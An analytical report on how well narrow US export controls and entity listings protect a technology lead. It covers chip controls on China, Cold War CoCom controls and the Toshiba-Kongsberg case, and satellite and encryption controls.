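# How well narrow export controls and entity listings protect a technology lead

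## How the controls work and how to judge them

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of a product, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires a government licence for it. States have long used such rules to keep weapons from enemies. They also use them to protect a technology lead, which is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. A government can cut off trade with a whole country, or it can use a narrow control, which covers only a few products, buyers or uses. Since 2018 the United States has imposed many narrow controls against China, most of them on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

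The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also lets it change the rules without consulting the public first. BIS chairs a process that includes the Departments of Defense and State, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the research arm of Congress.

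### By product, by buyer, by use

Product-based controls start from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Exporting a listed item to certain destinations requires a licence, whoever the buyer is. Most listed items need one for China, but for years BIS waived the requirement for civilian buyers in fields such as aerospace and microelectronics (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Listing an item could therefore do little to restrict its sale to China.

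The Entity List controls exports by buyer. It names foreign firms, institutes and people to whom listed exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. But it makes exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS restricted 5G technology for the telecoms company Huawei but not 4G, and it reportedly licensed over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both listed, between November 2020 and April 2021. A listing also covers only the parts of a firm that BIS has named. When Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed working with US suppliers. A BIS rule of September 2025 would have covered affiliates automatically, but the agency has suspended it until January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension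 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

Control by use depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The October 2022 rules, for instance, required licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. Since November 2026 the same approach has applied to chips in any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the use, which is much harder to observe than a product or a name.

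Many of the controlled goods never enter the United States, so BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei, so a factory in Taiwan that used American machines needed the US government's permission to fill a Huawei order. BIS extended the rule to advanced computing in 2022 and to chipmaking equipment in 2024.

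### One order, from purchase to delivery

Suppose Tencent, the Chinese internet company, orders H200s, powerful AI chips from the US firm Nvidia. The exporter first checks the control list and finds that the chip's performance means it needs a licence for China. It then checks the buyer. Tencent is on the US Department of War's list of Chinese military companies, but that list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself determine whether the licence is granted.

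Until January 2026, officials would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse it by default but could still approve a particular case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, if the exporter certifies that certain conditions are met. The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the chips must not be put to military use. Without these certifications, the presumption of denial still applies.

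The H200 chip is made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings it under US control. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from abroad, so the H200s go to the United States first. There, an independent laboratory tests a sample and the government collects a 25 percent tariff (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology). BIS and the other reviewing agencies then approve or deny the licence.

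Chips approved for export are not always delivered. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance arrived in August under Chinese import licences, which Beijing grants case by case, as reported by James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Licence records released on 19 November 2026 show that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000,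 some of them for Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Counting rules, licences or chips delivered therefore gives three quite different pictures of how tight the control was.

### "Small yard, high fence"

Officials in the Biden administration often described their policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the fence is how strictly the government guards them. The idea is that a government can be very strict about a few important technologies if it leaves everything else open, because most exporters then lose nothing and enforcement can concentrate on those few.

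A narrow control can serve an ambitious goal. The October 2022 rules covered equipment for logic chips at 14 to 16 nanometres or below and for the denser kinds of memory, but not the older chips used in cars and appliances. Yet *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan as saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

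BIS also widened the chip rules in 2023, a change that Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University studied in *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have put most of the world under a licensing system for AI chips. It would have covered a narrow range of products but nearly all buyers, so it makes sense to assess narrowness separately for products, buyers and uses.

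The table lists the main US measures toward China. Most dates come from the Congressional Research Service and BIS notices. Several early listings come from *US Restrictions Timeline*, an appendix to a journal article, and the December 2022 listings come from NDTV's *A Timeline Of How The US-China Microchip War Escalated* (2025). Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) are the sources for August 2022, and the law firm Pillsbury is the source for December 2025.

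| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| Aug 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act becomes law |
| Oct 2018 | The US bars sales to the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua |
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List |
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| Dec 2020 | BIS adds SMIC and dozens of other Chinese firms to the Entity List |
| Apr 2021 | BIS adds seven Chinese supercomputing organisations |
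| Aug 2022 | The US restricts some chip-design software and tells Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips need licences |
| Oct 2022 | BIS controls advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer uses |
| Dec 2022 | The US blacklists 36 more Chinese firms |
| Oct 2023 | BIS extends the chip rules to models designed to fall just below the 2022 limits |
| Dec 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and lists 140 more entities |
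| Jan 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Apr 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Aug 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| Sep 2025 | BIS extends listings to affiliates (suspended from Nov 2025) |
| Dec 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee |
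| Jan 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review |
| Nov 2026 | BIS controls chips in data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered firms |

### Four tests

Did any of this work? It depends on what the controls were for, and Tang and Tran found that US policy had never settled this. The aim might be to cap Chinese capability, to slow its advance, or merely to shape the conditions in which it develops. The complaint is an old one. The Congressional Research Service (2018) had already recorded criticism that the export control system lacked any systematic way to evaluate whether controls were effective. Four questions need separate answers:

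1. Did the control stop the sale?
2. Did the target then lack the capability?
3. Did the lead grow?
4. What did the control cost the side that imposed it?

A control can fail at the start. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, and the US company Cadence sold it chip-design software until 2021 all the same, for which Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025. A control can also stop the sale and still not deprive the target of much. SMIC never got the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that experts thought necessary for 7-nanometre chips, yet by 2022 it was reporting that it made such chips without them. (How many it could make, and at what cost, is another matter, and an important one.)

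Denying the target a capability doesn't guarantee a longer lead either. The target may get by on stockpiles, rented machines or better software, and the leader may slow down too. US chip companies warned in 2022 that controls could slow them down. They earned about half of the world's chip revenue, China was by far their largest market, and the lost sales would have paid for research. Lost sales therefore count both as a financial loss and as time taken off the lead. Other losses, such as legal fees or a broken collaboration between universities, may not shorten the lead, but they still count against the controls.

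Some people would reject the first test outright, because one apparent aim of selling the H200 was to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, and a stopped sale works against that aim. Tang and Tran doubt that the policy kept Chinese firms dependent, since China's push to build its own AI hardware and software did not seem to change.

### Counting the lead

The third test comes down to a subtraction:

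*change in lead = delay to the rival − delay to one's own side*

Each delay is how much later a side reaches a given capability with the control in place than it would have without it.

Suppose that without a control American firms would reach a certain capability in January 2028 and Chinese firms a year later. The control delays the Chinese firms by ten months, because they have fewer and slower chips. It also delays the American firms by three months, because their suppliers have lost Chinese revenue and do less research. The American firms then reach the capability in April 2028 and the Chinese firms in November 2029. The American lead grows by 7 months, from 12 to 19, even though the American firms reach the capability later than they would have without the control.

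If China then builds its own supply, Chinese chips might replace most of the missing imports for a later capability, cutting the delay for Chinese firms to two months. American firms would still run three months late because their suppliers would not have won back the Chinese customers. The lead would then be a month shorter than with no control. Later still, Chinese suppliers might do better than the imports would have, bringing Chinese firms forward by, say, four months.

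| Stage (lead without control: 12 months) | Delay to rival | Delay to own firms | Change in lead | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival depends on imports | 10 | 3 | +7 | 19 |
| Rival's own supply nearly as good | 2 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| Rival's own supply better than imports | −4 | 3 | −7 | 5 |

Informed guesses about how soon a rival such as China might get from the top row to the bottom one have varied a lot. CSIS quotes Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, who said in 2021 that export controls would push China to do everything itself within 15 years. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, expected a slowdown of "two to five years, not 10". A government could reasonably accept the later loss in exchange for the 7 months now if the capability that matters most arrives within a few years, but the same control looks like a poor choice in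 a contest that lasts decades.

The last two rows also assume that the control caused the rival to build its own supply. China announced a policy in 2014 to create a world-leading chip industry by 2030, well before the controls in the table. If China would have built the factories anyway, the control is responsible only for whatever it sped up.

### The missing comparison

It is hard to prove that an export control succeeded or failed because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If Chinese firms turn out to be eight months behind, a critic can say that the controls achieved little, and a supporter can say that the gap would otherwise have been two months.

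The estimated effect of controls on US sales of chipmaking equipment to China depends on the baseline. The Congressional Research Service puts these sales at $1.4 billion in 2014, $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024. Sales in 2024 were therefore $2.6 billion below their 2021 level. But they had grown by about 25 percent a year between 2014 and 2021, and at that pace they would have passed $13 billion by 2024, which makes the shortfall about $9 billion. Neither baseline is obviously right, because the first leaves out growth that was well under way and the second relies on a boom continuing for three more years. Buyers who expect a control also stockpile, which raises sales before it takes effect and lowers them afterward. Comparing firms is difficult too, because BIS is more likely to list a firm that is advancing quickly, so the firm's later success or failure partly reflects its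 condition before the listing.

Difference-in-differences estimates what would have happened without a measure by using a similar group that the measure did not target. If patents at listed firms rise by 5 percent after the listing while patents at comparable unlisted firms rise by 12 percent over the same years, the estimated effect of the listing is minus 7 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if patents would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the listing, and if the listing did not change what the unlisted firms did.

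Comparing listed firms and universities with unlisted ones can show what a listing does, because there are many of them and only some are listed. This method helps much less in judging the effect on the technology lead itself, because there is no country comparable to China that could still buy the chips.

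## Cold War controls on sales to the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. CoCom met in Paris and came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. NATO could not match the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons. It therefore relied on better technology, which it had to keep from the other side, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

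### Lists and vetoes

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish its members. They had a gentlemen's agreement to follow its decisions, which each enforced through its own laws. US aid held the group together at first, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A 1951 US law provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the East, but the US never did so.

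CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), such as computers and jet engines. Members needed CoCom's permission to sell the most sensitive of these. They could sell others up to a set quantity, or if they monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

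A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask the other members for an exception at their weekly meeting. Any member could veto it, but vetoes were rare. Members rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet American firms were behind 419 of that year's requests, partly because they were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers. Some allies suspected Washington of delaying their sales to help its own exporters. A panel of scientists, executives and former officials looked for evidence of this and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of the panel's 1987 report.

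The veto also made it hard to remove items from the list. One government could keep an item there after the others had stopped believing in the restriction, and the panel thought those others might then enforce it half-heartedly. A government could also bypass CoCom by exporting without asking for approval. In 1976 the American firm Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France, which had exported them without CoCom's approval. CoCom still rejected the American application because France never admitted to its sales (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*).

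### What the Soviets obtained anyway

In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West detailed papers on how the Soviet Union acquired foreign technology. Soviet ministries listed the Western hardware and documents they needed, and a central commission recorded which requests agents and buyers had filled. The 1987 panel treated the papers with some caution because the officials who wrote them had reason to exaggerate their successes.

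The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that, by their own account, the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements in a given year. Over 1976–80 they fully met about half, or more than 3,500, so some items they missed in one year may have arrived later. Western intelligence sources estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they obtained illegally. The controls seem to have made buying slower and more expensive.

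About 70 percent of what the Soviets acquired was under some form of export control. This figure does not measure how well the controls worked, because it counts only successful attempts. If the Soviets had tried to get 100 controlled items and obtained 35, along with 15 uncontrolled ones, 70 percent of what they acquired would have been controlled even though the controls had stopped 65 of the 100 attempts. The share was about the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, when controls were looser, but this does not show that the tighter rules failed. Stopping more purchases might lower the share, while adding items to the control list raises it.

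Export controls could not stop spies, who obtained much of the most valuable material, including radar that lets fighter aircraft find and attack targets below them. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, Western intelligence officials considered espionage more useful to the Soviet military than diversion, which is getting controlled products through another buyer or country. The panel concluded that controls rarely stopped an acquisition effort as well financed as the Soviet one completely. Nobody knew whether delays in obtaining Western goods had delayed any Soviet weapons.

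In 1985 a study for the Defense Department tried to estimate the value of what the controls had denied the Soviets. It drew on 2,000 licence applications, mainly rejected ones from 1983–84 for exports directly to the Soviet bloc. Military and technical experts picked out 79 that involved important technology with high potential for copying. They estimated that these exports would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year over 13 years, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend roughly the same amount to counter the improved Soviet forces.

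The panel doubted the study's estimates because the study assumed that the Soviets went without any technology for which a licence was refused. Nobody had checked whether they got it elsewhere or could have used it. The panel asked the Defense Department for the data behind the estimates and did not receive them. The estimate could also be too low in one respect, because firms that expected a refusal may never have applied. The panel did draw on the study's finding that only 79 applications, or 4 percent, mattered much. If that is right, most of the benefit of the controls probably came from a narrow range of products.

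### Controls or central planning?

The West kept its lead. In 1988 a National Research Council committee estimated that communist countries were as much as 5 to 10 years behind in most fields of computer technology (Markoff, 1988, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*). American firms had been producing 32-bit microprocessors since 1984. Soviet designers who visited the United States in 1988 said they were still working on prototypes and were two years from mass production, which put them about six years behind.

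The Soviet system was probably the main cause of the Soviet lag. Factory managers often ignored instructions to innovate because they feared missing their production quotas. Secrecy kept research institutes apart from one another and from the design bureaus that were supposed to use their results. Seymour Goodman, who led the 1988 committee, blamed poor manufacturing, uneven quality control, and social and political factors. Copying Western products was also difficult. The 1987 panel noted that American firms needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the process and equipment.

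The Soviet arms industry was the main target of the embargo, yet many of the weapons it put into service were as modern as Western ones. It had priority for money, scientists and the best Soviet technology, and it had the power to get innovations adopted. This suggests that organisation mattered more than access to Western goods. But the comparison is imperfect, because the arms industry also had first choice of what Soviet spies obtained abroad, and Western weapons often contained older technology than civilian products did.

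The panel thought that even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to help the Soviets close much of the gap, as long as the West kept innovating quickly. Relying on imported and often outdated equipment may even have widened the gap, particularly in computing. If the panel was right, the controls added little to the West's overall lead.

Official comparisons of US and Soviet technology don't show how well the controls worked. According to *Finding Common Ground*, the United States was ahead in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990. But the 1990 list left out nuclear warheads, where the two countries had been level, and split materials into two categories, so the counts are not directly comparable. Even a growing lead would not show whether the controls had caused it.

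The panel still wanted controls, partly because of what it called "keystone equipment": machines that help a country produce large quantities of other hardware. Losing a few units of most products would hardly matter, but a few precision grinders for ball bearings could help a whole industry. (The Soviets had bought such grinders legally.)

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union obtained keystone equipment for its submarines from Japan and Norway. According to Wrubel, an American spy ring led by John Walker had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviets then looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. A small Japanese trading firm put them in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

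Toshiba Machine supplied four milling machines for $17.4 million under a 1981 deal and four simpler ones for $10.7 million in 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each of the first four weighed more than 220 tonnes and could control movement along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls for them. CoCom's rules barred the sale of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that its machines had two. Kongsberg told the Norwegian government that its controls were for less advanced machinery. Both governments approved the exports.

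According to Wicken's *The Kongsberg/Toshiba affair* (1988), a Japanese man involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in December 1985. CoCom depended on each government to police its own firms, and it still took the United States well over a year to get Japan to admit the sale. Japan's government denied the allegations in 1986 and rejected them again that December, using information supplied by Toshiba, the firm under suspicion, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article from the CIA's in-house journal.

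How much damage the machines did is unclear. Claims about the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, Toshiba's lawyers reported that its employees had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, but a US government source replied that the submarines had become quiet only after the Toshiba machines arrived. The timing suggests that the machines helped, but once the Soviets knew their submarines were noisy, they had good reason to reduce the noise in other ways too.

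Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems. Most could handle only three axes, and Wicken judged that they hardly improved Soviet production technology. He considered only three orders serious violations. Years of leaks in ordinary machine tools could therefore do little harm, but a single supplier could cause a control on the most advanced ones to fail.

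Kongsberg had strong reasons to cheat. Its computer division was close to bankruptcy and specialised in the advanced systems that it could not legally sell to the East. Many European engineers and businessmen also saw CoCom's rules as a way of protecting American industry. After the case became public, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). The US Congress imposed trade sanctions on the firms in 1988.

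### What the controls cost, and where the effort went

The United States also required licences for many sales to other Western countries, because goods could reach the Soviet Union through them. In 1985 American firms exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods under licence, roughly 40 percent of all US manufactured exports. The controls covered a huge range of products and were narrow only in being aimed at the Soviet bloc and its military.

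Consultants hired by the 1987 panel estimated that export controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion a year, comparing the actual situation in 1985 with a hypothetical one in which every CoCom member ran the same control system. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion and lost sales to the Soviet bloc $1.4 billion. Administrative costs, reduced research spending, denied licences and lost profits at foreign affiliates accounted for about $0.5 billion each. The consultants linked the lost exports to 188,000 fewer American jobs. With a standard multiplier, the total loss came to $17.1 billion of national output.

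These figures measure what it cost the United States to have a different system from its allies, not the full cost of having controls. They also leave out any harm to university research. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, reports that Richard Perle, who had run export control policy at the Defense Department, called the estimate "complete rubbish". The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that he also objected that the panel included executives whose companies stood to gain from looser rules. But a former Air Force chief of staff chaired the panel, and a former defence secretary sat on it. The panel accepted that the assumptions were debatable and did not base its recommendations on the total.

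The evidence is better for analytic instruments, because the rules changed twice in a short time. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for about half the categories of instruments that had needed one. Eight months later it brought many of them back under control. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, analysts working for the panel found that exports rose about 7 percent above their expected level while the rules were looser. By the third quarter of 1985, after the controls returned, exports were 12 percent below that level. The evidence covers one industry over a short period, so it can't confirm the $9.3 billion figure, but it suggests that licensing reduced American firms' sales.

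An American firm waited 910 days for approval to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The spectrometer needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives, which several countries produced in the millions. During the wait, a German competitor sold several similar systems to the Soviet bloc.

Most licensing work had little to do with the Soviet bloc. Ninety percent of applications were for exports to non-communist countries. In a sample of 1,618 applications, two-thirds were for goods that any CoCom member could have sold to China without asking the committee. Officials took about as long to process these applications as those for more sensitive goods. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," a US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel.

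The panel recommended a shorter list, agreed with the allies and focused on technologies with clear military uses. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* called it impractical to control mass-market products such as some personal computers and memory chips. But the government found it hard to take products off the list. A product was supposed to come off if the buyer could get an equivalent from a country that did not apply the control, a condition called foreign availability. In four years the Commerce Department completed 20 assessments and found foreign availability in only three, and the Defense Department had in practice acquired a veto over the results. The panel also tried to write general criteria for choosing which technologies to control, but gave up after long deliberation.

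## Satellites, encryption and supercomputers: controls when buyers had alternatives

After the Cold War, American exporters faced more foreign competitors, and some controls covered products that buyers could get elsewhere or make themselves, including communications satellites, encryption software and supercomputer processors. These products differed in their availability from foreign suppliers and in how buyers responded once Washington restricted sales.

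### Satellites under arms-export rules

In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation and suggested other possible causes. The Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Congress was alarmed because satellite launchers have much in common with ballistic missiles.

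That same year, the United States had moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's looser rules for dual-use goods. Several members of Congress blamed this change for the breach, although Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket. Congress reversed the change, and from March 1999 satellites and all their parts again counted as weapons.

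The control covered a narrow range of products but applied to almost every buyer. An American firm needed the State Department's approval before it could discuss technical details with a customer, even one in Canada or France. The average wait for this approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The department refused only about 1 percent of licence applications, so most of the harm to exporters came from delay and uncertainty.

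Satellite buyers had alternatives to US suppliers. Three American and two European companies dominated the market for large communications satellites, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. After 1999 Chinese operators bought no satellites that were subject to the US rules, and ordered at least six from European and Israeli makers. Some friendly customers also left US suppliers. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery.

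European satellites often contained American parts, though, and a single controlled part brought the whole satellite under ITAR. European firms therefore turned to design-out, redesigning products to contain no parts from the controlling country. The French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The European Space Agency reportedly paid for replacements for some American components. Some governments began to require ITAR-free products when inviting bids.

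The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The 202 companies and business units that answered its 2007 survey reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR licensing in 2003–06. This was about 1 percent of the US space industry's revenue, but Hoffner puts it at 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales. A later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), put sales lost to export controls at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12. The industry's lobby estimated a loss of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is more than three times as much per year as companies reported in the 2007 survey. All these figures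 come from companies that stood to gain from looser rules, or from their lobby.

The reported losses are also too small to explain the fall in market share. American satellite makers' average revenue dropped from $6.6 billion a year in 1996–98 to $4.2 billion in 2002–06, a difference of $2.4 billion. The lost sales in the 2007 survey averaged $588 million a year. Even if all of them had been satellites, they would account for only about a quarter of the drop. (The survey left out contracts that firms never bid for, so the true share could be higher.)

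### Hoffner's reply

Hoffner gives five reasons to doubt that ITAR-free satellites did much damage to American manufacturers. One is that the studies stopped too soon. The US share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR.

He also objects to the baseline. Satellites had been under ITAR since 1976 except for about three years before 1999. Manufacturers' revenue is recorded in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996–98 came from satellites ordered under ITAR. The first ITAR-free satellite didn't fly until April 2005, so these satellites can't have caused the earlier fall in the American share.

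The telecoms crash coincided with the new rules. The satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned network. American firms had built most of the satellites for the big networks of the late 1990s, so their share before the crash was unusually high.

Hoffner's fourth point is that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time Washington relaxed the rules in 2014. The best-known design, the Spacebus 4000 from Alcatel's successor Thales Alenia Space, turned out to have contained controlled American parts all along. According to SpaceNews, the company said in August 2013 that US suppliers had mislabelled parts as commercial or dual-use since about 2000. The company had already dropped the product line, complaining that the State Department was trying to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR.

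Finally, Hoffner argues that Europe and China had their own reasons to build space industries, including security and jobs, and would have become competitors anyway. The same ITAR rules applied in the 1980s, so if they drove Europe to invest, it is odd that Europe didn't invest more then.

The 69 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Boucher (2014) reported in *SIA 2014 State of the Satellite Industry Report Shows Continued Industry Growth* that US manufacturing revenue jumped by a third in 2013 because of expensive satellites for the US government. Figures in the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) imply a US share of only 52 to 57 percent in each of the four years before 2013. In 2014 US government contracts provided 75 percent of American manufacturers' revenue. The Pentagon would not buy its spy satellites from foreign manufacturers,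 so a share that includes government satellites is little evidence of whether American firms could compete abroad. The fall from 63 to 41 percent has the same problem, because it comes from the same association's data.

Commercial satellites in geosynchronous orbit are a better test. They keep pace with the Earth's rotation and carry much of the world's satellite television. The American share of these satellites seems to have fallen modestly.

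| US share of | Before the 1999 change | After it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | 69% (2013), 63% (2014) |
| Commercial geosynchronous satellites | 72% of launches (1994–98) | 62% of launches (2002–06) | 65% of orders (2013), 57% of orders (2014) |

Hoffner is right that ITAR-free satellites did not push American firms out of the world market, but those firms did lose their Chinese customers, and foreign firms tried to avoid American parts. In the 2014 survey, 257 respondents said that US controls had encouraged foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products. One very large company had set up research facilities abroad to look into developing its own ITAR-free products.

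The end of the Spacebus line suggests that designing out American parts was harder than Alcatel had advertised, and that the State Department could still block a French satellite through its components. Washington had more power over components than over finished satellites, which several countries could build. The end of the line doesn't show that customers had lost interest in ITAR-free satellites.

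### What China could still do

The rules were supposed to slow China's rocket development. De Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, says they failed completely because China had enough satellites of its own to launch. He thinks they did stunt China's launch sales to foreign customers, most of whose satellites had American parts. China got back into that market only in 2005, with European satellites that supposedly had no American parts, according to China Daily (2011).

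China also developed its own communications satellite, the DFH-4, without US-controlled parts. It sold satellites to Nigeria, Venezuela, Sri Lanka and Pakistan, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *China's Design to Capture Regional SatCom Markets* (2018). The early ones were worse than what China had lost access to. Nigeria's, launched in 2007, failed after 18 months because of a solar panel fault. It is unclear whether China would have built the DFH-4 without the US rules, since it was investing heavily in space anyway.

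In 2012 the Departments of Defense and State concluded that most communications satellites contained no technology unique to the United States and were not critical to national security, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Satellite Industry Applauds DOD's Sec. 1248 Report on Satellite Export Controls*. Commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules in November 2014, but sales to China remained forbidden. Hoffner thinks Congress would not have accepted the change without that ban. The reform narrowed the control to China, the country that had prompted it, 15 years after Congress had imposed it on all countries.

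### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key. Someone without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has far too many to try them all.

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition. From 1992 it let companies export mass-market products fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. The control was meant more to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages than to protect a technology lead.

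The 40-bit limit soon looked far too low. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using idle time on his institute's computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the US government allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

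Meanwhile, strong encryption was available abroad, often for free. The mathematics had been public for years, and a good programmer could turn it into software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread overseas. The government investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later exported PGP's source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned. In Australia, Eric Young co-wrote a free library for encrypting web traffic, and another Australian program, Fortify, restored 128-bit encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser.

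*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. A determined buyer could therefore find an alternative, but the count doesn't measure how many people used one.

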